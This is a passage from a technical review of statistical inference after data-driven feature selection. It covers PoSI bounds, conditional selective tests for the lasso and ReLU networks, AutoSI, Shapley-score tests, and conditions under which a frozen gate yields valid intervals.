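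Fixed cells therefore raise the threshold only a little, even when there are many. Smaller cells have larger standard errors, as would any analysis of so few people. The borders could come from established categories such as tumour stage, or from a clustering of the inputs that ignores the outcomes. In the last row of the table, the analyst uses the labels to choose among 1,000 ways of dividing the people, all written down in advance. The threshold in that row is a Bonferroni bound.

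The intervals must be much wider if the labels can put the borders anywhere. A large enough network can place any set of training rows in one cell, provided that no two people have identical inputs. If we multiply each person's noise by their value of a single feature, about 500 of the 1,000 products will be positive, and those will average about 0.8. If the gate puts these people in one cell, the t-statistic for the feature there is about 0.8 × √500, or 18, even though the feature has no effect. Leaving out people whose products are positive but small raises the t-statistic slightly, and the best cutoff gives 0.6363 × √1000, or about 20. This is the same calculation as in Bachoc and colleagues' result, with rows in place of features.

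Scheffé's method gives an upper limit on the threshold, because no t-statistic, for any cell and any set of features, can exceed the Euclidean length of the noise vector. That length is below 32.8 in 95% of datasets of 1,000 people. The threshold that covers every possible gate is therefore between about 20 and 32.8, and both bounds grow like the square root of the sample size.

Collecting more data does not help, because in a cell with a fifth of the people, the standard error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size while the threshold grows like the square root. With the threshold at its upper limit, the interval extends about 2.3 noise standard deviations to each side with 1,000 people, and more than 2.2 with a million. In the cell of 200, a feature would have to account for about 84% of the variance in the outcome to be significant, compared with 5% when the borders are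 fixed. The noise is also hard to estimate. Cells that can follow every row leave no leftover error, so the estimate would have to come from repeated measurements or other data.

### Borders that move but keep a simple shape

When the labels can move the borders, but not completely freely, the intervals sometimes need to be only modestly wider than with fixed borders. Bontemps, Bachoc and Neuvial (2025), in *Inference post region selection*, study measurements that come in a fixed order, such as readings along a chromosome. An algorithm uses the readings to pick out stretches, and the analyst wants an interval for the true mean of each one. Bontemps and colleagues look for a multiplier that makes the intervals wide enough to cover the means of all stretches containing at least a given share of the data.

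They prove that, for long sequences, the distribution of the largest error over all these stretches depends on the minimum share but not on the number of readings. They estimate the multipliers from a million simulated sequences. If the only permitted stretch is the whole sequence, the 95% multiplier is the usual 1.96. It rises to 3.035 if each stretch must contain at least half the data and to 3.824 if it must contain at least a tenth.

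These thresholds are low for the number of choices they cover. A sequence of 1,000 readings has 125,751 stretches that contain at least half of it, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests would require a threshold of 5.07. A threshold of 3.035 is enough because the stretches overlap. Moving one end of a stretch by one position adds or removes one reading out of at least 500, so the error in the mean hardly changes.

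Bontemps and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 simulated readings of DNA copy number. The simulation had ten true breakpoints, and they told the algorithm to find 20. All the intervals still contained the true means, and the intervals on either side of the false breakpoints overlapped. The same comparison could show whether two cells of a gate differ. If the true means on both sides of a border are equal, the two intervals have at most about a 5% chance of not overlapping.

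Their multipliers also apply to one simple kind of gate, again by a new calculation. Suppose the gate divides people by age, a variable chosen in advance, and each cell is an age range containing at least a tenth of them. The gate uses the labels to choose both the borders and which of the ten features to keep in each range. Since every feature is 1 or −1, a feature's slope is the mean outcome after reversing the sign for people whose feature is −1, so the results for means apply. Dividing the 5% equally among the ten features leaves 0.5% for each, and Bontemps and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 4.487 for this level. This is higher than the 3.28 for fixed borders but far below 20. The café's gate, which changes its mask at a single temperature, would qualify if warm days and cold days each made up at least a tenth of the data.

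Most neural gates would not. An age range has only two ends, but the border of a neural gate's cell is a surface in a space with one dimension per feature, and its shape depends on thousands of network weights. The cell may be curved or consist of several separate pieces. Even a gate that uses only longitude and latitude, such as the one for Beijing property sales, can have cells of almost any shape. Bontemps and colleagues extend their method to more dimensions, but only for rectangular regions of a regular grid.

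A neural gate that cannot form every possible group of people needs a lower threshold than one that can. Calculating that threshold requires working out which groups of these 1,000 people the network could form under different labels, and how much those groups overlap. Training may also be unlikely to find the groupings that exploit the noise most, but this doesn't lower the PoSI threshold, because the guarantee must hold however the groups were selected.

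## Tests that condition on the choice having been made

Conditional selective inference allows only for the choice the gate made, whereas PoSI intervals are wide because they allow for every choice it might have made. The analyst compares the test statistic with the values it would take in datasets that lead to the same choice. Together, these datasets form the selection event. The test loses almost no power if the choice was clear-cut, but it can lose nearly all its power if the choice was close. The analyst also has to work out the selection event, which is easy when the choice is the largest of several measurements, feasible for the lasso and some neural networks, and much harder for a gate trained on the data under test.

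### A winner and its runner-up

Suppose several candidates each have one measurement, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation one. The analyst tests whether the candidate with the largest measurement has a true mean of zero. The largest measurement is 2.5 and the second largest is 2.3. If the analyst had chosen this candidate before seeing the measurements, the one-sided p-value would be 0.006, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.5.

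The conditional test considers only datasets in which the same candidate wins. The measurement needed to win varies between datasets, so Neufeld and colleagues also fix the runner-up at its observed value. The candidate then wins whenever it measures more than 2.3. If its true mean is zero, its measurements in these datasets follow a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the bell curve above 2.3, scaled up to a total probability of one. The p-value is the share of this distribution above 2.5:

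P(Z > 2.5 given Z > 2.3) = 0.0062 / 0.0107 = 0.58

A candidate with no effect rarely measures above 2.5. But among such candidates that have already exceeded the runner-up's 2.3, more than half also exceed 2.5, so a winning measurement of 2.5 is not evidence of an effect. If the winner measures 4.0 instead, the probability of exceeding 4.0 divided by the probability of exceeding 2.3 is 0.00003 / 0.0107, or 0.003, and the finding is still significant. Treating the runner-up's measurement as fixed discards some information but keeps the test valid, because if the false-alarm rate is 5% for every possible runner-up, it is also 5% on average.

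A confidence interval consists of all the true means that a test of this kind would not reject.

| Winner | Runner-up | Ordinary p | Conditional p | Ordinary 90% interval | Conditional 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.006 | 0.58 | 0.9 to 4.1 | −12.5 to 3.5 |
| 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 1.9 to 5.6 |

The conditional interval for the close race extends down to −12.5 because a very low true mean is compatible with the data. A candidate with such a mean would almost never exceed 2.3, but if it did, it would probably do so only slightly, as this one did.

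The same calculation, applied here to a gate for the first time, corrects the simplest version of the pure-noise example, in which the borders of the five cells are fixed, the features are orthogonal within each cell, the noise level is known, and the gate keeps the feature with the largest absolute t-statistic. If the two largest absolute t-statistics are 2.5 and 2.3, the conditional p-value is again 0.58. Testing each cell's selected feature this way reduces the chance of a false alarm in a cell from 40% to 5%.

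The penalty on kept features changes the selection event. With λ at 0.02 and 200 people in a cell, the gate keeps a feature only if the absolute value of its t-statistic also exceeds √(200 × 0.02) = 2. If a kept feature has a t-statistic of 2.1 and the runner-up has 1.5, the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.036. The conditional p-value is 0.79, because the gate could only have kept a feature whose t-statistic exceeded 2 in absolute value.

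### From a winner to the lasso

The lasso's choice depends on many comparisons at once, but Jason Lee and colleagues showed in 2016 that conditioning on it also gives a truncated normal distribution. Their argument reduces the problem to one dimension. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) sets out this reduction in general form.

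Let y be the list of n outcomes, with unknown means μ and Gaussian noise of known covariance Σ. The estimated coefficient of a selected feature is a weighted sum of the outcomes, ηᵀy, where the weights η depend on which features the lasso selected. The target is the submodel coefficient, ηᵀμ. Any dataset can be split into the estimate ηᵀy and a remainder that is independent of it. The analyst fixes the remainder at its observed value and lets only the number z = ηᵀy vary, so the possible datasets lie on a line:

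y(z) = a + bz, where b = Ση / (ηᵀΣη) and a = y − b(ηᵀy)

In the definition of a, y is the observed list. Moving along the line changes the estimated coefficient and nothing else about the data. The remaining task is to find the values of z for which the lasso would select the same features.

Once the selected features and the signs of their coefficients are fixed, the lasso's coefficients are linear functions of the outcomes. Its solution remains the same in this sense as long as no selected coefficient changes sign and no omitted feature becomes correlated enough with the residuals to enter. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in y. On the line, each becomes an upper or lower limit on z, so together they define an interval. If the true coefficient is zero, z follows a normal distribution truncated to that interval. Allowing other combinations of signs adds more intervals, and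 the p-value is

p = P( |Z| ≥ |z_obs| given that Z lies in one of the intervals )

where z_obs is the observed estimate and Z is normal with mean zero and variance ηᵀΣη. The result is exact at any sample size, but the noise must be Gaussian with a known covariance, and the lasso's penalty must be fixed in advance.

### Which errors the guarantee averages over

Neufeld and colleagues use a simulation to show how conditional coverage differs from the unconditional coverage that PoSI provides. One candidate has a true mean of 4, and the others have a true mean of zero. The analyst picks the largest measurement and computes either an ordinary 90% interval or one with a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. Coverage over 2,000 datasets was as follows.

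| Datasets counted | Bonferroni | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The true best candidate wins | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another candidate wins | 81.1% | 0% |

These figures imply that the wrong candidate won in about 9% of the datasets. A wrong candidate has a true mean of zero and can win only when its measurement is unusually large, so the ordinary interval around that measurement never contained zero. The Bonferroni interval's overall coverage exceeds the nominal 90% because its coverage is above 90% in the easy datasets, which are far more common.

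Neufeld and colleagues argue that conditional coverage should usually be the goal. If a government adopts the training programme with the best trial result, a Bonferroni interval is most likely to mislead it when it has adopted the wrong programme, so one mistake compounds the other. Conditional coverage also leads directly to a p-value for the selected target, whereas an unconditional guarantee does not, because it averages over different targets. Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, since a rate of at least 90% for every possible choice is at least 90% on average.

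The case for the weaker goal is mostly practical. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning can remove almost all power, in which case unconditional coverage may be more realistic. Someone who publishes many gene rankings and cares about the overall error rate could reasonably accept it. But people who read masks are often most interested in an unexpected feature, such as STATH in the breast cancer ranking, and unexpected choices are the most likely to result from noise. An interval that is reliable mainly when the gate picks the obvious features gives these readers little protection.

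### Neural networks that select part of an input

*Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2021) extended conditional tests to neural networks. A network trained beforehand divides an image into an object and a background. The null hypothesis is that the two regions have the same true average brightness. An ordinary test rejects it too often because the network can draw the border around pixels that noise has made brighter. The selection event is the set of images that the network would divide in the same way.

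Duy and colleagues find it for networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of the image, and its decision about each pixel is a linear inequality, as in the lasso. The computer starts at one end of the line of possible images and calculates where the first unit will switch. It updates the linear function there, calculates the next switching point, and continues to the other end. It then collects all the stretches on which the network divides the image the same way it divided the observed one. A network has exponentially many combinations of unit states, but in their experiments the number encountered on the line grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

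A simpler version keeps only the stretch around the observed image where every unit stays in its observed state. This is valid, but it over-conditions, meaning it fixes more than the choice itself, and it reduced power in the simulations.

Duy and colleagues tested 120 images of pure noise at each of four sizes, from 16 to 1,024 pixels. The conditional test kept false positives near the intended 5%, and the ordinary test did not. On brain images, 939 with tumours and 941 without, the conditional test had a false positive rate of 5.7% and detected 68.3% of real differences. A permutation test, which reran the network on images with shuffled pixels, had a false positive rate of 64.0%.

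Later work applied the approach to other ways of highlighting part of an input. In 2023, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi published a test for salient regions, the parts of an image that an explanation method marks as important. Shiraishi and colleagues published one for attention maps in vision transformers in 2024. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The explanation method gives each node a score between zero and one, and the test compares the average feature values of nodes scoring above 0.7 with those of nodes scoring at most 0.3. In simulations with 1,000 graphs per setting and up to 256 nodes per graph, the false positive rate stayed near 5%.

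They then applied it to brain recordings from 28 scalp sensors, dividing each sensor's one second of data into ten segments and treating each segment as a node. They trained the network on 15 participants and tested it on 40 others. In one recording without the brain response of interest, the ordinary p-value was misleadingly small, while the conditional p-value was large.

### Signal in the input is not reliance

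These methods select separately for each input, as a gate does. Nishino and colleagues point out that double dipping is unavoidable in that setting, because an explanation of one recording has to come from that recording and there is no second copy on which to test it. The null hypothesis is about the true values in the input, the noise is measurement error in the input, and the labels play no part. The guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about how the network was trained and holds even if the training data were poor.

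A significant result therefore does not show that the model relies on the highlighted part. The map could highlight a sensor whose voltage really is higher, even though changing that voltage would not change the prediction. Conversely, a network might rely on a rhythm that has the same average voltage as everything around it, and the null hypothesis would then be true. For a clinical table, the comparison would often make no sense, because the average of a patient's age and tumour size has no meaning.

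The technique for tracing the selection event would still work for a frozen gate if the gate uses rectified linear units and keeps a feature when its score exceeds a threshold. It could show, for example, whether a patient's mask would have changed if the laboratory errors had been slightly different. Duy and colleagues' method does not support the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions and appears in many gates. Nishino and colleagues say that sigmoid functions can be approximated by straight pieces, but that some parts of graph transformers cannot easily be approximated this way.

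### Deriving the selection event from code

Until recently, a statistician had to derive the selection event by hand for each new algorithm, and exact methods could handle only linear or quadratic inequalities. Katsuoka and colleagues automated the derivation with the AutoSI library. The user writes the selection algorithm as ordinary numerical code. AutoSI runs it along the line y(z) and stores every intermediate quantity as a ratio of two polynomials in z instead of a single number. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing such ratios gives another ratio of polynomials.

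Whenever the algorithm compares two quantities, AutoSI records the inequality that decided the outcome. An outcome can change only where one of the polynomials in these inequalities is zero, so the nearest zeros on either side of the current point bound an interval on which every decision, and therefore the selection, stays the same. AutoSI then restarts the algorithm just beyond that interval and continues along the line.

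The algorithm must be deterministic, use only these arithmetic operations, make its decisions by comparing quantities it has calculated, and always finish. A lasso qualifies if its penalty is chosen by cross-validation with R², the share of variance explained, as the score. In each fold, R² involves a ratio of two quadratic functions of z. Adding three folds gives a ratio of polynomials of degree six, and comparing two such scores gives an inequality of degree twelve, which no earlier exact method could handle.

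Katsuoka and colleagues tested AutoSI on simulated data with 20 features and 100 to 400 observations, using 1,000 null p-values for each sample size. AutoSI kept false positives near 5% for all three selection methods, including the cross-validated lasso. On seven real datasets, they repeatedly drew 100 observations, selected features with the cross-validated lasso, and recorded how often each test rejected at the 5% level. AutoSI rejected in 84% of the draws from data on airfoil noise and 34% of those from data on red wine, compared with 65% and 13% for a Bonferroni correction. The over-conditioned version, which used only the stretch around the observed data, rejected in 2% to 8% of draws across the seven datasets. These rates only suggest how powerful each test is, because nobody knows which features matter in the real datasets.

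### A test for features with high Shapley scores

Shida and colleagues extended exact tests to Shapley scores, a popular measure of feature importance, in November 2026. In their work, a feature's score is the average reduction in loss from adding it to a model, taken over all subsets of the other features and weighted so that each subset size has the same total influence. Their procedure fits regressions on fixed bell-shaped functions of the features, chooses the penalty by cross-validation, and selects the features with the highest scores.

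Because those functions do not depend on the outcomes, each score is a quadratic function of the outcomes, as is each cross-validation error. The selection event is therefore a set of quadratic inequalities, and it includes the choice of penalty. The test statistic is the length of a projection of the outcomes, so its null distribution is a truncated chi distribution instead of a truncated normal. (A chi distribution describes the length of a list of independent standard normal variables.)

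In simulations with ten features and no signal, the procedure used 20, 40 or 60 observations to select two features, and the analyst tested one of the two at random. Over 10,000 datasets per setting, the conditional test rejected 4.6% to 5.2% of the time, the ordinary test 14% to 26%, and a Bonferroni test at most 0.04%. On eight real datasets, the conditional test rejected more often than Bonferroni at 20 and 40 observations. For concrete strength, with 40 observations, the conditional test rejected 40% of the time and Bonferroni 13%. At 60 observations, Bonferroni rejected slightly more often on two of the eight datasets.

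The guarantee requires fixed inputs and independent Gaussian noise with a known variance. For the real data, Shida and colleagues set the noise standard deviation to the standard deviation of the whole outcome, so those experiments do not check the error rate. The guarantee covers a single selected feature, and an analyst who decides to test the feature with the highest score must include that decision in the selection event. The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, which rules out an exhaustive calculation for data such as the 100 genes in the breast cancer example.

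Another difficulty is that different features can have the same null hypothesis. Shida and colleagues give an example with two correlated features, each represented by one function. If the outcome depends only on the second feature, the null hypothesis for the first is false as well. A significant result for either feature therefore shows that at least one of them matters, but not which one, as with the two copies of height.

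### Intervals of infinite expected length

Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021, as Neufeld and colleagues recount, that intervals from this kind of conditioning can have infinite expected length over repeated datasets, even though each interval may be finite.

The average length of the conditional 90% interval is infinite because the gap between the winner and its runner-up can be arbitrarily small. When the gap is small, the interval extends below the runner-up by about 3 divided by the gap, which is about 15 for a gap of 0.2 and about 30 for a gap of 0.1. Gaps between 0.05 and 0.1 occur about half as often as gaps between 0.1 and 0.2 but produce intervals about twice as long, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. Each further halving of the range adds about that amount again, so the total grows without limit.

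A per-input gate should often choose one feature over another by a narrow margin, as it may when two genes are strongly correlated. A conditional interval for the chosen feature's effect could then be too long to use, and the weak signals in the gate's small cells make this worse. When the cells are fixed, the length of a PoSI interval does not depend on how close the choice was. In the pure-noise example with five fixed cells, a feature with a t-statistic of 3.5 is significant under PoSI, which requires 3.28. Its conditional p-value is about 0.69 if the runner-up's t-statistic is 3.4, and about 0.003 if it is 1.5. The second p-value is strong evidence, but only for that one cell.

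### When the gate was trained on the tested data

Suppose an analyst trains a gate and a predictor together on 1,000 labelled people, sees that the gate keeps feature 7 in one cell, and tests feature 7 on the same people. The labels are now the random quantities, and the selection event is the set of label lists for which the whole training run would have ended in the same choice. This event must account for every use of the labels, including choosing the penalty and deciding when to stop training. The analyst can fix the starting weights and the order of the data by reusing the random seed.

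The method of Duy and colleagues does not extend to this case. A trained ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input but not in its training labels, because training repeatedly multiplies quantities that depend on those labels.

AutoSI can handle multiplication, so in principle it could trace a simple training run, but the degree of the polynomials would grow quickly. The following calculation, which does not come from AutoSI's developers, illustrates this. If a model's output is a gate weight times a predictor weight times a feature, and it is trained by plain gradient descent on squared error, both weights are polynomials of degree one in z after one step. The next gradient contains the product of one weight and the square of the other, so the degree triples with each further step and reaches 19,683 after ten. The most complicated example in Katsuoka and colleagues' experiments had degree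 twelve. Training a real gate takes thousands of steps. AutoSI also doesn't support the exponentials used in many gates or the square roots used in the popular Adam optimizer.

Even a perfect description of the selection event might not help much. If the target is the slope on feature 7 among the 200 people in a cell, moving one person across the border changes the target, so the event must fix the membership of the whole cell as well as the feature. When the labels determine the borders, a small change in the labels may put someone near a border on the other side of it. The stretch of the line that preserves the cell would then probably be short, which would make the confidence interval wide.

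The form of the outcome is another obstacle. Exact tests assume Gaussian noise, while the breast cancer gate learned from four subtype labels.

### Rerunning the selection instead of describing it

Two methods rerun the algorithm many times instead of describing the selection event mathematically. *Inference after black box selection* (Markovic, Taylor and Taylor, 2019) describes one, which moves the data along a line, reruns the whole selection at each point, and records whether it selects the same feature again. The method then fits a curve s(z) to these yes-or-no results to estimate the probability of selection at each point. The test uses the ordinary normal density multiplied by s(z) and rescaled. With a sharp cutoff at 2.3, s(z) jumps from zero to one at that point.

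The algorithm may be random, and the outcomes need not be normal if the relevant summaries of the data are approximately normal in large samples. Markovic and colleagues apply the method to stability selection, which runs the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the features that the lasso often selects.

Liu and Panigrahi (2025), in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps*, generate complete synthetic datasets under the null hypothesis, run the selection on each, and keep those where it gives the same result as on the real data. They then train a normalizing flow, a neural network that computes an invertible transformation, to map the test statistic's distribution in the kept datasets back to its distribution without selection. The analyst applies this transformation to the observed statistic and runs an ordinary test on the result.

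If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true conditional distribution and the learned one is at most ε, the false-alarm rate of a 5% test is at most 5% plus √(ε/2). The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. To guarantee a rate of at most 6%, ε must be at most 0.0002. With ε at 0.02, the bound is 15%, although the actual rate may be much lower.

Either method could in principle handle a jointly trained gate, but each rerun would require training the whole model again, and the number of reruns depends on how much the analyst conditions on. In the pure-noise example with fixed borders, all ten features are equally likely to be chosen in each cell. A synthetic dataset therefore has a one in 100,000 chance of reproducing the choices in all five cells, and 1,000 matches would take about 100 million training runs. Liu and Panigrahi suggest holding part of the data fixed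 to make matches more frequent, although this reduces power somewhat. If the labels also determine the borders, exact matches would be even rarer.

Conditioning on a less detailed selection event would be more practical. The analyst could condition only on the gate having kept feature 7 for one patient, and test the slope on feature 7 in a group defined without the labels, such as all patients with the same tumour stage. The target would then stay the same when the gate's borders moved. In the pure-noise example, one synthetic dataset in ten would match, so 1,000 matches would take about 10,000 training runs. Markovic and colleagues' method might need fewer, because it only has to learn a one-dimensional curve. This design is valid under the conditional argument, but it has not been tried on a gate, and its result would apply to the chosen group of patients, not the group the gate found.

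## Which kinds of independence a learned gate satisfies

An analyst needs neither a wider multiplier nor a selection event if the gate's choices were independent of the outcomes under test. Even a frozen gate, whose parameters were fixed before anyone used those outcomes, may be independent of the data in one sense and not in another. The breakdown into four conditions below is new, although it builds on published results.

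### Four conditions

Write θ for the gate's parameters. The data under test consist of n inputs, each with a response, which is usually the label.

- (a) Training did not use the responses under test. More exactly, θ is independent of those responses once the inputs are known.
- (b) Given θ, each mask depends on the input alone and not on the response.
- (c) Given the inputs, the responses still contain random noise.
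- (d) Each mask depends only on the values it keeps.

Under (a) and (b) together, the masks are independent of the responses given the inputs:

P( responses | inputs, θ, masks ) = P( responses | inputs )

By (a), knowing θ reveals nothing more about the responses, and by (b), θ and the inputs determine the masks. The responses in a gate cell therefore behave as if a researcher had chosen the cell and its features in advance. Gates that draw their masks at random also satisfy (b) if the draws do not depend on the response.

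Condition (c) gives a test some random error to measure. The café's gate violates condition (d) by taking the temperature as input and then dropping it, but condition (d) doesn't affect coverage.

New rows do not guarantee (a). If the test set contains second samples from tumours in the training set, both sets share whatever is peculiar to those tumours. People can also break the condition without retraining anything. Berk and colleagues include human judgement among the ways a model comes to depend on the responses, for instance when an analyst decides afterwards that a variable is not worth the cost of collecting. If someone trains several gates and keeps the one that is most accurate on the test rows, that choice depends on the test responses, even though none of the training runs used them.

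### Four situations

The table applies the first three conditions to four situations. It assumes that the measured outcomes are noisy, as clinical outcomes are. Condition (d) is missing because it depends on the rule the gate has learned, not on the situation.

| Situation | (a) Training ignored the tested responses | (b) Mask ignores the response | (c) Response is noisy | Ordinary interval, given the inputs |
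|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate trained on the tested data | No | Yes | Yes | Not valid |
| Frozen gate on fresh data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Valid for the slope within the cell |
| Frozen selector that also sees the label | Yes | No | Yes | Not valid |
| Model's own output as the response | Trivially | Trivially | No | No random error to measure |

A gate trained on the tested data fails (a) because the labels affect its masks through θ, even though the gate takes only inputs when it runs. A regression tree also assigns people to groups by their inputs alone, and it fails for the same reason. This is why its ordinary intervals had such poor coverage in Neufeld and colleagues' simulation without a signal.

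The ordinary test works when a frozen gate is applied to fresh data. In the pure-noise example, the gate keeps feature 7 in one cell because of a chance correlation among the original 200 people. In a new sample, feature 7 is significant in that cell 5% of the time instead of 40%. The analyst may also drop more coefficients after looking at the new inputs. Berk and colleagues give the example of setting aside a feature that the others in the submodel predict almost perfectly, a choice that doesn't use the responses.

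An analyst who freezes the gate still needs to account for multiple tests. With five cells, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 23%, and an analyst who reports only the cell with the smallest p-value has used the fresh responses to select it. Freezing the gate also does not guarantee enough data in each cell. If only three of the new people fall in a cell, its interval is valid but too wide to be useful.

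A designer might also give the selector the label as an input, perhaps to mark the findings that support a diagnosis already made. Suppose feature 7 and the label are independent standard normal variables, and a frozen selector keeps feature 7 whenever it has the same sign as the label. In a fresh sample of 1,000 people, it keeps the feature for about 500, and among them the slope of the label on feature 7 is about 2/π, or 0.64. The expected label is zero for everyone, so the true slope is zero, but an ordinary test puts the estimate about 18 standard errors from zero. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the selector uses each new label too.

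If the selector sees a frozen model's predicted label, the mask still depends only on the input, because the prediction is a function of the input.

### Sorting people by their inputs changes the target

A frozen gate leaves the ordinary interval valid, but it may target a different quantity from the one the analyst has in mind. Suppose the outcome is y = |x| plus noise, where x is symmetric about zero. Over the whole population, the best-fitting line has slope zero, because the rise on the right cancels the fall on the left. If a frozen gate puts everyone with x above 0 in one cell and everyone else in another, the slope is 1 in the first cell and −1 in the second. An interval from the first cell that contains 1 and excludes 0 is correct for that cell, but not for the whole population.

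Buja and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations I* that the slopes of the best-fitting linear model depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the relationship between the inputs and the average outcome is not linear. The result compares populations that share this relationship but have different input distributions. A gate cell is such a population whenever its borders depend only on features in the submodel. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), uses this dependence on the input distribution to define a misspecified model.

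Different slopes in two cells are therefore weak evidence that a feature works differently in two kinds of people. For example, a risk score might equal the square of tumour size for every patient, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 2 centimetres. A gate that divides the patients at 1 centimetre then produces a slope of 1 for small tumours and 3 for large ones, although the formula is the same for both. Buja and colleagues point out that two studies with the same variables can disagree for this reason. They also note that a straight line approximates a curve better over a narrow range, so the line in each cell may fit well enough that an analyst misses the common curve.

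Cell borders that depend on dropped features can create a slope within a cell even when the slope in the whole population is zero. Let features 7 and 8 be independent and standard normal, and let the outcome be feature 8 plus noise. A frozen gate puts people in one cell if the two features have the same sign, and keeps only feature 7 for them. In this cell the slope of the outcome on feature 7 is 0.64, the same as for the selector that used the label.

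When the selector had access to the label, the target was zero and the estimate was biased. Measuring the same 500 people's outcomes again, with new noise, would expose the error because the slope would vanish. When the gate sorts people by feature 8, the target is 0.64. That slope would remain in a second measurement and appear in any new sample sorted by the same gate, and an ordinary interval would cover it at the stated rate. Yet feature 7 has no relationship with the outcome in the whole population and adds nothing once feature 8 is known. The association comes from how the gate groups people. Selection on inputs can therefore produce a real but misleading association that replicates in independent data.

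### These inputs or future inputs

The phrase "given the inputs" in the table also limits what the interval covers. Buja and colleagues divide the error of an estimated slope into two parts:

estimate − population slope = (estimate − slope for these inputs) + (slope for these inputs − population slope)

The "slope for these inputs" is the slope the analyst would get if these people's outcomes had no noise. The first part of the error comes from that noise, and the ordinary standard error accounts only for this part. The second part arises because another sample would contain different people. It disappears if the relationship is linear, because without noise every sample would give the same line. If the relationship is curved, anyone generalizing to future patients in the cell has to allow for both parts. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it "perilous" to ignore the randomness of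 the inputs when the model is wrong.

For a single feature x with mean zero, let δ be the vertical distance between an outcome and the population's best-fitting line. In large samples, the variance of the estimated slope is

E[x²δ²] / ( n · E[x²]² )

The ordinary formula replaces E[x²δ²] with E[x²]·E[δ²], which is correct only if large errors are no more common at extreme values of x than elsewhere. The "sandwich" standard error estimates E[x²δ²] directly from each row's residual. Resampling whole rows, inputs and outcomes together, gives nearly the same standard error.

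Buja and colleagues compared ordinary and sandwich standard errors on data about homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The t-statistic for the percentage of industrial property was 2.82 with the ordinary standard error and 1.53 with the sandwich. For median income, though, the sandwich standard error was smaller, at 0.108 compared with 0.187. These differences may come partly from noise that varies between tracts, because the sandwich also allows for that. An analyst who tests a frozen gate's cells on fresh data can use the sandwich without any other change, provided each cell contains enough people for a large-sample approximation.

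### When the response is the model's own output

Some analyses, such as L2X, replace the label with the model's output to describe the model instead of the disease. With the model and inputs fixed, every output is a constant. Conditions (a) and (b) then hold trivially, because a constant is independent of everything, but condition (c) fails.

Statistical software will still return a p-value. If an analyst runs a model whose output is x² + 0.1x on evenly spaced values of x between −1 and 1, the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.1 however many values they use. With 50 values, the ordinary p-value for that slope is 0.19. With 5,000, the estimate is almost 14 standard errors from zero. The regression treats the curve x² as noise, so the p-value reflects how many times the analyst ran the model, even though uncertainty about the model is the same in both analyses.

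Researchers who work with computer simulations met this problem long ago, since running the same code on the same inputs normally gives the same result. *Computer Experiments* describes two ways to introduce the randomness a confidence interval requires. One is to treat the function as random, as Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) do in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*. The uncertainty is then about the outputs for untried inputs. This is useful when a simulation takes a lot of computation to run, but an analyst can usually run a gated model on as many inputs as necessary.

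The other way is to choose the inputs at random, which suits a claim about how a model behaves over a population of patients. Buja and colleagues illustrate the resulting uncertainty with two samples of five points each, drawn without noise from the same curve. The two samples have different best-fitting lines.

The ordinary standard error can be badly wrong here. If the model's output is |x| and the inputs are standard normal, E[x²δ²] is 3 − 6/π, or 1.09, but the ordinary formula uses 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. The true standard error is therefore √3 times the ordinary one, and a nominal 95% interval based on the ordinary one contains the population slope of zero only about 74% of the time in large samples. The sandwich standard error corrects this. In a cell with only positive x, the output is exactly x, so the slope is 1 in every sample.

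If the inputs supply the randomness, condition (a) must also change to require that the gate be independent of the inputs under test, not only of the responses. A gate like L2X's, trained on the outputs for 1,000 patients, may have adapted to the particular points on the curve that those patients happened to sample, so the analyst needs new patients but not new labels.

### The φ-test and its revision

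The φ-test, the first version of *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025, shows how easy it is to confuse these conditions. It relied on the argument that a choice made from a fixed model and fixed inputs is not random. The φ-test concerns a ranking over the whole dataset rather than a per-input gate, but the same argument would apply equally to a frozen gate.

The φ-test uses SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. Averaging the absolute size of a feature's contributions over many inputs gives its importance. The φ-test keeps the most important features, fits a linear regression of the model's output on them, and uses selective inference to compute p-values for the coefficients. It relies on a lemma that the screened set is non-random, so the correction does not have to account for the screening.

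The lemma is right if the model and the inputs are fixed. But then the outputs are fixed too, whereas the p-values assume that the outputs contain Gaussian noise. The SHAP contributions for an input add up to the model's output minus a baseline, so if the outputs varied, the contributions and their ranking would have to vary too. The p-values therefore rely on repeated datasets with new outputs but the old SHAP contributions, which no model could produce.

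Accounting for noise in the outputs would bring back double dipping. Suppose the outputs were pure Gaussian noise, and the analyst computed SHAP from a linear model fitted to them, using ten uncorrelated features with values of 1 and −1. Each feature's SHAP importance would then be the absolute value of its slope, so the most important feature would also have the largest t-statistic. A 5% test that treated that feature as chosen in advance would give a false alarm 40% of the time, as in the pure-noise gate.

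Kim and colleagues defended the Gaussian noise as a working model, a convenient approximation and not a description of where the outputs come from. In their experiments they also split the sample, screening features on one half and running ordinary t-tests on the other. Splitting prevents the screening from using the tested rows, and it also supplies randomness if the rows are a random sample of some population. But that randomness comes from the inputs and not from Gaussian noise, so the t-tests need sandwich standard errors instead of ordinary ones.

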